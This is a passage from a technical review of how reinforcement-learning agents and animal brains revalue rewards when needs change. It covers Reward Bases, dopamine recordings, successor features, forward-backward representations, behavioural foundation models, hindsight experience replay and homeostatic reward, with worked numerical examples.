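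Both methods needed some retraining after each change, which Millidge and colleagues attribute to estimates that were still approximate after limited experience. By the strict standard of the revaluation test, the agents passed only in part, because they did better immediately but reached their best performance only after further changes to their learned estimates.

### Evidence from dopamine neurons

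If brains use something like Reward Bases, some dopamine neurons should respond more to prediction errors about food and others more to prediction errors about drink. Millidge and colleagues looked for this pattern in Lak and colleagues' recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that signalled different amounts of juice or banana, and its earlier choices had shown how much it valued each.

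All 19 neurons responded more to pictures of higher value. In 7 of them, the strength of this effect also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. At the threshold used, about one neuron in 19 would pass by chance, and none of 1,000 shuffles of the reward labels produced as many as 7. Two neurons fired clearly less than usual at the picture for the larger banana reward, although it was the monkey's second favourite. The preferences were fairly stable between the first and second halves of the recordings.

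Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of food and drink, so Millidge and colleagues simulated a network of 10 dopamine neurons with mixed preferences, connected at random to 50 neurons in the striatum, the brain region that learns from dopamine. After training, the network gave nearly the right value for each picture whether the simulated need was for juice or banana. Storing separate predictions therefore doesn't require a separate set of neurons for each kind of reward, and an artificial network might also store them in overlapping form.

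Millidge and colleagues call the monkey evidence preliminary, and it is thin. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* uses the same group's work to support a different view, that dopamine responses reflect a single scale of subjective value. Both readings could be partly right, since the responses of all 19 neurons varied with the reward's value and those of 7 also varied with its type. Nobody changed the monkey's needs during the recordings, so the data can suggest that its brain distinguishes types of reward but can't show that it weights them by need.

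A rat experiment tests the weighting more directly. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) trained hungry rats to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water. Before some sessions, the rats had unlimited access to one of the two rewards for an hour. The experimenters then measured dopamine in 8 rats. On the first trial with each lever, before the rats had received either reward in that session, dopamine was lower after a lever came out if it was the one for the reward they had just filled up on.

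A single cached value per lever would not have changed before the first reward. Reward Bases produces the drop by lowering one weight. Millidge and colleagues fitted two weights to eight measurements and reproduced the drop, along with the main features of the responses to the rewards. When the rats were hungry again, dopamine returned to its old level at the first presentation of the cue for the previously unwanted reward. This also fits the model, in which the weight changes but the stored prediction does not.

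But the first-trial result is better evidence that the lever reminded the rats of a particular reward than that they calculated the reward's new worth without tasting it. Each trial began with a cue that identified the lever five seconds before it came out. When that cue first appeared, dopamine was lower than in earlier sessions by about the same amount for both rewards. The selective drop came only once the lever was out. Reward Bases does not explain this delay, since the cue already identified the reward. Papageorgiou and colleagues concluded that the rats needed experience of the reward in the new state to update their response to the cue fully. The rats may also have learned the reward's reduced worth earlier, while filling up on the pellets or sugar water.

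*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* reports that the response to a food cue, presented without food, fell promptly in 14 rats that had just eaten for half an hour. This fall may reflect a general loss of interest, so it doesn't show whether the change is specific to one kind of reward.

### When need also affects learning

In the basic model, an agent learns about every kind of reward at full speed regardless of its current needs, but animals often don't. Millidge and colleagues describe a study in which fish preferred a stimulus they first encountered while hungry to an equally palatable one they first encountered while full. In another study, animals trained while full later had dopamine responses to the food but not to the cue that preceded it, as if they had never learned what the cue meant.

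To account for this, Millidge and colleagues also tried a version in which need scales the prediction error. Need then enters the learning rule twice, and the correction becomes

Vᵢ(x) becomes Vᵢ(x) + a·mᵢ²·dᵢ

An agent with a weight of 0.5 learns at a quarter of the full speed, and an agent with a weight of 0 learns nothing. The suggested benefits are that the brain may save energy and learn faster when a need is urgent. But learning this way makes an agent less flexible. A robot, for example, could pass a charger every day while its battery was full and still not know where to find one when the battery ran low.

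This version also works poorly with the proposed rule for setting weights. The salt simulation uses this version with a weight of −1, which gives full-speed learning because its square is 1. If the weight came from the gap between ideal and actual sodium, a rat in balance would have a weight of 0 and would learn nothing about which lever brings salt, so it would have no prediction to revalue when a shortage came. An engineer who wants instant revaluation has good reason to use the basic version, which lets the agent learn about things it doesn't yet need.

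### The old policy inside the forecast

Even accurate forecasts and correct weights can lead an agent to the wrong choice. Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a junction where it can take either 1 unit of food or 1 unit of water, but not both. Right leads to 0.5 units of water. The agent trains while hungry, so it always goes left and takes the food, except for a few early trials in which it learns what the other places hold. Ignoring discounting, long practice leaves it with these stored values:

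| Choice | Stored food | Stored water | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty | Water it could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Now the agent becomes thirsty instead of hungry. It sets the food weight to 0 and the water weight to 1, which gives left a score of 0 and right a score of 0.5. It goes right, but it should have gone left and taken the water.

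The forecasts are correct, since an agent that goes left and then behaves as it always has will get no water. But value is defined as an average over the agent's own future actions, so each Vᵢ describes what will happen under the policy used during training. Changing the weights revalues those consequences exactly, but it doesn't change the actions that lead to them. A thirsty agent placed at the junction could choose the water, because it has a separate forecast for each option there, but it has no reason to go to the junction on its own.

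Millidge and colleagues prove that their method gives the value of the current policy for any weighted sum of the reward types, not the "optimal value function" they claim. The two are the same when the agent has no later choices to make, or when the best later choices stay the same as the weights change. They were the same in the salt experiment because the squirt followed the lever whatever the rat did, so neither the experiment nor its simulation could have revealed the problem.

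In the room simulation, an attempt ended when the agent reached the valuable object, so its forecasts for the other two came from attempts in which it was usually heading somewhere else. After a different object became valuable, those forecasts could be poor guides even if the agent had learned them perfectly. This may account for some of the retraining that Millidge and colleagues attribute to limited experience. The successor representation would have the same problem, because its expected visits also depend on the agent's habits.

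Training the agent to explore more helps only partly. If it had chosen at random at the junction, its stored water value for left would be 0.5, and the thirsty agent would have no preference between left and right. Storing the best possible result for each need separately causes a different error. The agent would store 1 for food and 1 for water on the left, so when both hungry and thirsty it would expect a total of 2 there, though it can get only 1. It would therefore prefer left to a third place that offered 0.75 of each, for a total of 1.5.

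The agent may not discover its mistake. If it always takes the better-scoring option, it keeps going right, gets the 0.5 it expected and has no error to learn from. To find out, it has to try left occasionally while thirsty. Even if each visit moved the stored water value a tenth of the way towards 1, left would score higher than right only after seven visits, which would count as retraining. An agent that keeps forecasts for several policies can avoid much of this error, but it needs more storage.

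### Salt that is good only up to a point

The weighted sum also assumes that, if a single dimension measures the amount of salt, twice as much salt is always twice as good or twice as bad. Rats don't respond this way, even when they have enough sodium. In *Lick rate analysis of sodium taste-state combinations*, Breslin, Kaplan and colleagues (1993) gave groups of rats salt solutions of different strengths and counted their licks during the first three minutes of drinking. Among rats with normal sodium, licking rose with concentration and then fell. A single weight on the amount of salt can't make weak solutions attractive and strong ones repellent.

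Deprivation makes the problem harder. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) reports that rats short of salt still prefer a moderately salty solution to an extremely salty one, even though both have become more attractive. Suppose the moderate solution contains 0.5 units of salt and the strong one 1 unit. A weight of −1 makes them worth −0.5 and −1, so the rat prefers the moderate one. A weight of 1 makes them worth 0.5 and 1, so the deprived rat should prefer the strong one. The ranking reverses with the sign of the weight, which is the problem that led Zhang and colleagues to reject a negative κ.

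Smith and Read solve this problem by adding a second need, to avoid dangerously high sodium. Only the strong solution threatens this need, and in their example the threat always lowers that solution's value by 2 points. The table gives their values for three levels of salt need, and the last row applies the same arithmetic to a fourth.

| Salt need | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
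| −1 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

At a salt need of 3, the model correctly predicts that both solutions are attractive and that the moderate one is better. This result holds only when the need is between 2 and 4, because the strong solution becomes attractive above 2 and overtakes the moderate one above 4. Smith and Read acknowledge that a strong enough need for salt reverses the preference.

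Some biological evidence supports two salt dimensions. *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons*, a review of work in mice, describes one group of neurons that makes sodium more appealing during a shortage and another that reduces the aversion to strong salt. This complicates the repair, because if a shortage also halved the 2-point penalty, the strong solution would overtake the moderate one at a need of 2 instead of 4. The review also reports that mice short of sodium prefer high-sodium solutions, so the preference for moderate salt may not hold for every species or every degree of shortage.

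Reward Bases can include a salt-danger dimension because it allows any number of reward types, each of which can depend on the situation in a complicated way. It is less helpful when needs change as the agent satisfies them. For example, a thirsty and slightly hungry agent might have a weight of 1 on water and 0.5 on food. One path offers 4 units of water, and another offers 2 units of water and 1 of food. Reward Bases values the paths at 4 and 2.5. If 2 units of water are enough to quench the agent's thirst, the first path is worth only 2 and the second is better. The method overvalues the first path because it applies the present weights to the whole forecast, including water that the agent will reach only after it has stopped being thirsty.

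A designer can add a reward type for each exception, such as "water beyond the first two units", but the agent has to learn a separate forecast of each type for every situation before the need arises. If the designer adds a type on the day of the shortage, the agent has no forecasts for it yet, and no choice of weights can supply them.

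## Successor features: one set of predictions, many reward functions

The thirsty agent in the junction example went the wrong way because it had a forecast only for the behaviour it had practised while hungry. If it had also had a forecast for taking the water, it would have gone left. Successor features make it practical to keep several such forecasts and rescore them all when a need changes. Later methods replace the separate forecasts with a network that covers a continuous range of behaviours, and researchers have used these methods to control simulated and real humanoid robots.

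### From places to features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that an agent should treat two places as similar when similar places follow them. His successor representation, which Millidge and colleagues compared with Reward Bases, therefore describes each place x by M(x, x′), the discounted number of visits to x′ that the agent can expect from there. The value of x is

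V(x) = Σ M(x, x′)·r(x′)

Suppose a corridor leads to a hall and the hall leads to a larder, where the trip ends. With the discount rate g at 0.9, the corridor's entries are 1 for itself, 0.9 for the hall and 0.81 for the larder. The agent learns these entries by the temporal-difference rule, treating an arrival in each place as a reward. If only the food in the larder matters, and it is worth 10, the corridor is worth 8.1. If the agent has just eaten and wants only the water in the hall, worth 5, the corridor is worth 4.5. The agent can work out this new value without another trip.

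An agent can't keep a count for every place if its position varies continuously. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced places with features, which are measurements of what happens at each step, such as whether the agent has just picked up food. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of the features:

r = Σ mᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i and mᵢ is its weight. For each policy π that it stores, the agent learns how much of each feature lies ahead if it takes action u in situation x and follows π from then on:

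ψᵢ(x, u; π) = E[ φᵢ + g·φᵢ′ + g²·φᵢ″ + … ]

Each prime marks one step later. These forecasts are the successor features, and multiplying them by the weights gives the value of the action:

Q(x, u; π) = Σ mᵢψᵢ(x, u; π)

Successor features with one feature for each place are the successor representation, as the review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes. With one feature for each kind of reward and only one policy, they amount to Reward Bases.

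The weights can serve as the need signal. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty. They also describe a firm with a fixed production line and changing prices, where each new price list is a new set of weights. They point out that the formula can represent any reward function, because one of the features could be the reward itself, but this helps an agent with a new need only if the agent was already predicting that feature.

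### Choosing among stored policies

Barreto and colleagues call their rule for choosing an action generalised policy improvement. The agent takes its current weights and calculates the value of each available action under every stored policy. It keeps the highest value for each action, and then takes the action whose highest value is greatest:

choose the u that maximises maxⱼ Σ mᵢψᵢ(x, u; πⱼ)

It repeats the calculation after every step, so it can start out following one stored policy and finish with another.

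In the junction example, the agent now has a second stored policy, which takes the water at the junction.

| Choice | Food and water ahead if it later takes food | Food and water ahead if it later takes water | Score when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

Left scores 1, so the thirsty agent goes left, and at the junction the same calculation leads it to the water. The rule also avoids the opposite mistake, in which an agent that is both hungry and thirsty expects to get 1 food and 1 water on the left. Left scores 1 for this agent too, rather than 2, because every score comes from a single policy that the agent could follow.

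The agent can learn the second policy without ever having been thirsty. Barreto and colleagues' method can learn the forecasts for one policy from experience gathered under another, so a hungry agent that occasionally tries the water could also train for thirst. Someone has to decide in advance which needs the agent should train for before it has them.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the forecasts. If each stored policy is the best one for some earlier set of weights mⱼ, they can also limit how far the combined policy falls short of the best possible policy for the new weights m:

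Q*(x, u) − Q(x, u) ≤ [2/(1 − g)]·(φₘₐₓ·minⱼ‖m − mⱼ‖ + ε)

Q* is the value under the best possible policy, and Q is the value under the combined one. ‖m − mⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and an earlier set, and only the nearest earlier set counts. φₘₐₓ is the greatest length (norm) of the feature vector at any step, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The agent loses little if it has trained on a similar need and its forecasts are accurate. The possible loss grows as g approaches 1, because later rewards then count for more.

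This bound is of little use when a need changes completely. If φₘₐₓ is 1, g is 0.9 and the forecasts are perfect, the loss is at most 20 times the distance from m to the nearest trained need. But the reward at each step lies between −‖m‖ and ‖m‖, so no policy can be worse than another by more than 20‖m‖ anyway. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is less than ‖m‖. For an agent trained only on hunger, with weights (1, 0), the distance to pure thirst, (0, 1), is 1.41. Pure thirst has length 1, so the bound is uninformative. If the same agent is hungry and slightly thirsty, at (1, 0.2), the bound is 4, compared with a limit of 20.4 without it.

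The rule can also fail when an agent has several needs at once. In the earlier example, A offered 3 units of food, B offered 3 of water, and C offered 2 of each, so an agent that was both hungry and thirsty should have gone to C. If it can go there directly, it will, since C scores 4 under any policy. But suppose all three places are behind a door, and a shelf outside the door offers 1.6 units of each. The hungry policy goes through the door to A and the thirsty policy goes through it to B, so the door scores 3 under both. The shelf scores 3.2, so the agent stops there. It does better than either stored policy, as the theorem guarantees, but misses the score of 4 it could have had at C.

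*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* uses a similar gap to study people. In that experiment, an agent that kept every policy from training would make the same choices as one that planned with a full model. An agent that kept only the best policies would sometimes choose differently, so the researchers can test which of the two a person resembles.

### Four rooms and a robot arm

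Barreto and colleagues first tested their method in a simulated space of four rooms with 12 objects in three classes. The reward for picking up an object depended on its class, and the reward for reaching a goal in the farthest room was 1. Every 20,000 steps, the rewards for the three classes changed to random values between −1 and 1, for a total of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice as much per task as agents that reused old policies in a simpler way. Those agents earned about twice as much as agents using Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method that stores one value for each action.

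In one version, the agent had to learn its own features from the first 20 tasks, during which it earned no reward. It still seemed to reach good performance sooner than the version with features that predicted the reward exactly. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent more to learn from.

The four-room results are evidence of faster learning, not of instant revaluation. After each change, the agents had to learn the new weights from rewards, and they trained a new policy for every task. The revaluation test would instead give the agent the weights and measure only what it did before its first reward.

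Their second experiment comes closer. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only 4 of them. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, and the weights were 1 for the current target and 0 for the others. As the agent trained on one target, it also got better at reaching the rest, including the 8 it never trained on. The agent was given the weights for each task, so it did not have to learn them.

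Each of those 8 targets was like a new need for the agent, so the result is a modest success at the highest grade of the revaluation test. The success depended on the designers, who had included the distance to every test target among the features, much as Millidge and colleagues gave their simulated rat a salt dimension. They also set the weights. Barreto and colleagues mention that an agent could in principle compute the weights directly from its observations, before seeing any reward. A built-in evaluator would do this, for example by raising the weight on salt when a sensor detects low sodium.

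### Learning the features too

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed a method that does not require the designer to list features. Their agent explores without any reward and learns two functions, which they call forward and backward representations. Each produces a list of d numbers. The backward list B(x′) describes x′ as a destination. The forward list F(x, u, z) describes where the agent is heading if it takes action u in x and then follows the policy labelled z, where z is also a list of d numbers.

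Training adjusts the two functions until their product, F(x, u, z)·B(x′), matches how often that policy will visit x′, relative to how common x′ is in the training data. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) When somebody later specifies a reward, the agent takes two steps:

z = the average of r(x)B(x) over remembered situations

choose the u that maximises F(x, u, z)·z

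The second line works because the value of an action is the expected visits to each situation multiplied by the reward there. Replacing the expected visits with F·B gives the value as F(x, u, z)·z. The policy labelled z always picks the action with the highest value under its own value function, and any policy that does this is optimal. If training is perfect, the argument holds for any reward function.

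At the junction, thirst and hunger give different labels z, and the forecast for going left changes with the label. The agent in effect has a stored policy for every possible z, whereas with generalised policy improvement it has only a short list of stored policies.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in the video game Ms. Pacman, where the agent had to reach chosen points on the screen without being caught. In each case their best version matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. Lists of about 100 numbers were enough for the game. With only 25 numbers, the agent in one of the mazes often stopped right next to its goal.

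Touati and Ollivier also gave the trained agent rewards that a goal-trained agent could not have handled without more training. The agent went around forbidden places and, when offered two equally good targets, went to the nearer one. An agent that adds up separate values for the two targets can get this wrong, because the best value for reaching either one is not the sum of the values for reaching each. They show successful routes for these tasks but do not report success rates.

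Whether the agent passes the revaluation test depends on how it gets the rewards in the formula for z. If it has an evaluator that rates remembered situations under the present need, it can compute z from memory and pass without tasting anything. But if Touati and Ollivier's agent can get rewards only from the environment, it has to explore again to collect samples. A salt-deprived agent would then have to taste the salt first, so it would fail the test.

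### A humanoid that takes rewards as instructions

Researchers call such a system a behavioural foundation model. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a model that yields near-optimal policies for any reward function with little or no further computation. The name is an analogy to language models, which are also trained once on broad data and then respond to many prompts.

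Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, built a behavioral foundation model called Meta Motivo for a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. Random movements would mostly make this body fall, so they combined forward-backward training with 29 hours of recorded human motion. They trained a second network to distinguish the model's movements from the recorded ones, and rewarded the model for movements that this network could not tell apart from the recordings.

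After training, Meta Motivo was given 45 reward functions for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward, 50 poses to reach, and recorded motions to copy. On the reward functions, it was compared with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained from scratch on each one. The table compares two sizes of the model with the best agents trained separately for each task.

| Test | Trained for each task | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
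|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the 45 rewards | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| New motions copied successfully | 94% | 83% | 84% |

On the 45 rewards, the smaller model reached 61% of TD3's performance and the larger one 72%. Across all measures, the smaller model averaged 73.4% of the best specialised result. The comparison on rewards and poses slightly favoured the specialised agents, because Tirinzoni and colleagues used the best of five training runs for TD3 and the average of five for Meta Motivo.

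The scores may understate how often the model did the rewarded task. Fifty people watched clips of both systems and judged them to succeed about equally often on the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. A reward for moving forward does not specify how to move, and TD3 gained points from movements that looked unnatural. If the revaluation test is whether behaviour is right at the first encounter, Meta Motivo does better than 61% suggests.

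Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds for each reward: 7 to rate stored situations, 3 to work out z and 2 to run the movement. A planner with access to the true simulator scored 17.8% higher but took at least 30 minutes. Meta Motivo's learned parameters did not change during the 12 seconds, though the process was not quite instant. None of the 45 rewards had appeared in its training, so it partly meets the highest grade of the test. It had the forecasts and the behaviour for these new needs, but the experimenters provided the evaluator as a formula.

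### Can one representation serve every reward?

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. Its single policy can follow a motion, reach a pose or maximize a reward without retraining. Other recent work has tried to improve how such models learn and how they choose z.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many numbers in each list as there are combinations of situation and action. A room of 36 squares with four possible moves needs 144 numbers per list, and a body that moves continuously needs infinitely many. With shorter lists, the error in the estimated values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. This is compatible with Touati and Ollivier's theorem, which assumes perfect training, but it means that no practical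 version can be right for every reward.

Training may also fail to converge, because the forecasts and the policy depend on each other and change together. Zheng and colleagues trained the method for 100,000 steps in a world with three situations and three actions, and it did not reach the correct answer. They claim only that the usual proof of convergence does not apply, which does not show that the method cannot converge.

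Their alternative, one-step FB, learns forecasts only for the policy that produced the training data, then picks the best action for each z. In their tests, it scored higher than the original method on eight of ten sets of simulated tasks, and about 1.4 times as high on average. Much of the improvement came from a four-legged robot, whose score rose from 246 to 645. Several of the other differences were within the variation between runs.

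This simpler method brings back the junction problem, in which an agent that had chosen at random between food and water had no reason to go left when thirsty. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may fall short when the best behaviour takes more than one round of improvement to reach. The method's good results suggest that unstable training hurt performance on those benchmarks more than forecasts tied to an old policy did. The results might be different for an agent that has to revise a whole sequence of choices.

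*TD-JEPA* (2025) learns features by predicting a compressed description of future situations, and finds z by fitting a weighted sum of those features to sampled rewards. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses an even simpler target, a compressed description of just the next situation. It is too early to rank these methods. TD-JEPA beat one-step FB on only one of the ten sets in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but they note that earlier papers using the same benchmarks reported inconsistent results.

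*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that existing models contain better policies than the ones they select. A short search over z, guided by rewards from the environment, finds some of them. An agent that relies on this search can fail the revaluation test even if its forecasts stay unchanged, because it needs to experience the outcome before it knows which z is good. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes both such fine-tuning and planning at the moment of choice from its definition of the field, though the revaluation test allows such planning.

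### When the features leave out the new need

Suppose an agent has one taste feature, "unpleasant", which is 1 for both strong salt and a bitter drink. When the agent runs short of sodium, its evaluator correctly rates salt at 2 and the bitter drink at −1. The agent has to express both ratings as a single weight on "unpleasant". The best-fitting weight is the average rating in its memory, so it depends on how often the agent has met each taste.

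| Memories of salt and bitter | Weight on "unpleasant" | Response to both cues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 salt for every bitter | 0.5 | Approaches |
| 1 salt for every 2 bitter | 0 | Indifferent |
| 1 salt for every 3 bitter | −0.25 | Avoids |

The evaluator is right in all three cases, but the agent still can't want the salt without also wanting the bitter drink. Whether it approaches or avoids them depends on chance events in its history. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, and the middle row illustrates this limitation.

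*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that if the new reward is exactly a weighted sum of the learned features, fitting the weights recovers it perfectly, and the resulting policy is optimal in the ideal case. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee is possible even for rewards that are not such a sum, but such guarantees weaken as the new reward moves away from the old ones. Barreto and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for one reward loses at most 2δ/(1 − g) under another, where δ is the largest difference between the two rewards at any step and g is the discount factor. If the reward for salt rises from −1 to 2, δ is 3, and with g at 0.9 the loss could be as much as 60, far more than the salt's new reward of 2.

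The agent could at least notice the problem, because in the first row of the table it predicts 0.5 for both tastes while its evaluator gives 2 and −1. Barreto and colleagues suggest monitoring such errors to detect that a task has changed. A large error that no choice of weights removes would suggest that the features lack something needed to predict reward. The agent still would not know which cue leads to salt, but it could be cautious about acting on its estimates.

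The learned features may not include salt. Touati and Ollivier expect short lists of features to preserve broad, long-range patterns in where the agent goes and to blur local details. A brief taste that has no effect on where the agent goes next could therefore be lost. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, found that the same features are best on average for three quite different families of random rewards, assuming that the agent's policy stays close to a reference policy. That is encouraging for a general-purpose robot, but features that are best on average can still leave out the outcome that a particular shortage makes important.

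Designers sometimes leave variables out of B deliberately. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier trained B only on the agent's position. This made learning easier, and the agent could pursue any reward that depended on position, but no others. Meta Motivo senses only its own body, so it can't handle tasks that require it to navigate or use objects. A low battery could not make it go to a charger, even if an evaluator accurately rated being there. Touati and Ollivier advise designers to include in B whatever variables they expect rewards to depend on. For an agent that may run short of sodium, that means adding a salt sensor and training B on its readings while salt is still worthless or unpleasant.

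## Networks that take a goal or a bodily state as an input

The agents described so far keep their predictions separate from their preferences and combine the two when they choose. A simpler design gives one network both the situation and a goal or a reading from the agent's body, and the network learns during training how to combine them. Such a network responds immediately to a new goal or need, but how well depends on what its training covered.

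### One network for many goals

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained single networks to estimate V(x, goal) for every situation x and every goal in a chosen set. They expected goals to resemble one another as places do, so a network that can estimate values for reaching one corner of a room should need to learn little more to estimate them for the square beside it.

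In the design Schaul and colleagues used most, one half of the network turns the situation into a short list of numbers, and the other half turns the goal into a list of the same length. The value is the dot product of the two lists, as in Touati and Ollivier's later work. This split let Schaul and colleagues train the network in two steps. They first put known values in a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each goal, and factored the table into short lists whose dot products reproduced it. They then trained each half of the network to produce its own lists. In a small maze, this was about ten times as fast as training the whole network directly.

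The mazes were grids with lava squares that killed the agent. In one, Schaul and colleagues trained a network on the correct values for a random half of the possible goals, and it then gave useful values for the other half. In a harder test, the network had to learn a two-room maze by trial and error, with no correct values to copy. Learning was less stable, and the agent's behaviour fell short of the best possible. The network still generalised well as long as training covered about a quarter of all pairs of situation and goal.

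Another test used the game Ms. Pacman, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet. A network trained on 29 pellets produced value maps for 5 other pellets that looked much like the maps from value functions trained on those 5 directly. The comparison was mostly by eye, so it provides little evidence of how well an agent would play.

The networks could evaluate situations for new goals with their parameters fixed, as the revaluation test requires. But the experimenters supplied the goals, and Schaul and colleagues set aside the question of where goals come from. They also report rapid learning that would not pass the test because it involved further training. A network that went on training with new goals did well after about 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for a network that started from scratch.

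### Learning from attempts that missed

A goal-conditioned network needs some successes to learn from, but an untrained agent may never reach a difficult goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits. The agent flips one bit at a time to try to match a target row, and gets a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeds. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost certainly get −1 every time and learn nothing about which flips were useful.

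"Hindsight Experience Replay" also trains the network on each failed attempt as if the agent had been aiming for a result it reached. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a box 30 cm and the box stops after 20 cm. Under the original goal, every step earned −1. The algorithm stores the attempt as it happened, then stores a copy with the goal changed to 20 cm and the rewards recalculated. The last step of the copy earns 0, for success. After many misses of different lengths, the network has examples of how to push a box 12, 20 or 35 cm, and can use them to estimate what 30 cm requires.

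Changing the goal afterwards is legitimate because the goal affected which actions the arm chose, but not how the box moved when the arm pushed it. The method requires a learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn about one policy from experience gathered under another. The designer must also supply a rule for finding a goal that a given situation satisfies, and a formula for the reward under any goal.

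Without relabelling, a deep Q-learning agent could solve the problem for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. With relabelling, it solved it for up to 50 bits, or about a thousand trillion rows. It could have visited only a tiny fraction of these in training, so most of the targets it reached must have been new to it. Generalising to new targets is unusually easy in the bit problem, though, because flipping whichever bits are wrong works for every target.

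In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The arm succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. Without relabelling, the learning method solved none of the three tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations led to some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly.

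The best results came from using substitute goals that the arm reached later in the same attempt, and adding four or eight relabelled copies for each original. With more than eight copies, performance fell because the original goals made up too little of the training data. Training on many goals also made learning faster when the experimenters cared about only one of them.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the pick-and-place policy on a real arm, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained with the box's exact position, but the real robot had to estimate the position from a camera. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all 5. Five trials are few, but input only slightly less accurate than in training was enough to make the policy fail.

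Relabelling teaches the agent about the goals it happens to reach, which may be far from the intended ones. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the hope is that the learned values will carry over to the intended goals. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) presents a more pessimistic view of distant goals, because the chance of reaching them by random exploration falls exponentially with distance. Researchers still build on relabelling, and *GCHR* (2025) combines it with another technique meant to reduce the experience an agent needs.

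Relabelling is attractive for instant revaluation because an agent learns how to bring about outcomes it does not currently want. If a training episode ended with a squirt of salt, the algorithm could store "salt in the mouth" as a goal the agent had achieved, even if the agent found the salt disgusting. If an evaluator later selected salt as the goal, the agent would already have learned a route to it. As with successor features, this works only if the designer has included salt in what the agent records.

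### Reward as the relief of a need

A reading from the agent's own body can take the place of the goal. This needs a rule for how much each outcome is worth in each bodily state, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions steady. Each condition i, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a present level hᵢ and an ideal level hᵢ*, its set point. The drive D measures how far the whole body, H, is from its set points:

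D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its ideal. An outcome K changes the levels, and its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

With a single condition, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Let the set point be 10. At level 4, the drive is 6² = 36. A gain of 3 raises the level to 7, where the drive is 9, so the reward is 36 − 9 = 27. At level 9, the drive is 1. The same gain raises the level past the set point to 12, where the drive is 4, so the reward is 1 − 4 = −3.

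So the same outcome can be good or bad without anyone setting a weight by hand. The formula also handles some cases that a single weight on the amount of salt cannot. An animal at its set point should dislike strong salt, because a gain of 3 is worth −9, whereas a weight proportional to its shortage would leave it indifferent. Moderate salt can also remain more valuable than strong salt during a shortage. Suppose a moderate solution adds 6 units and a strong one adds 12. At the set point they are worth −36 and −144. At level 3 they are worth 48 and 24, so both are attractive but the moderate one is still better. The strong one becomes better only when the shortage exceeds 9.

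Needs also affect one another. If the agent is 6 units short of water and has enough food, drinking 3 units of water gives a reward of 27. If it is also 6 units short of food, drinking the same amount lowers the drive from √(6⁴ + 6⁴) = 50.9 to √(3⁴ + 6⁴) = 37.1, so the reward is only 13.8. Keramati and Gutkin point to evidence that animals behave this way, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. A weighted sum of separate forecasts could reproduce the effect only if its weights changed.

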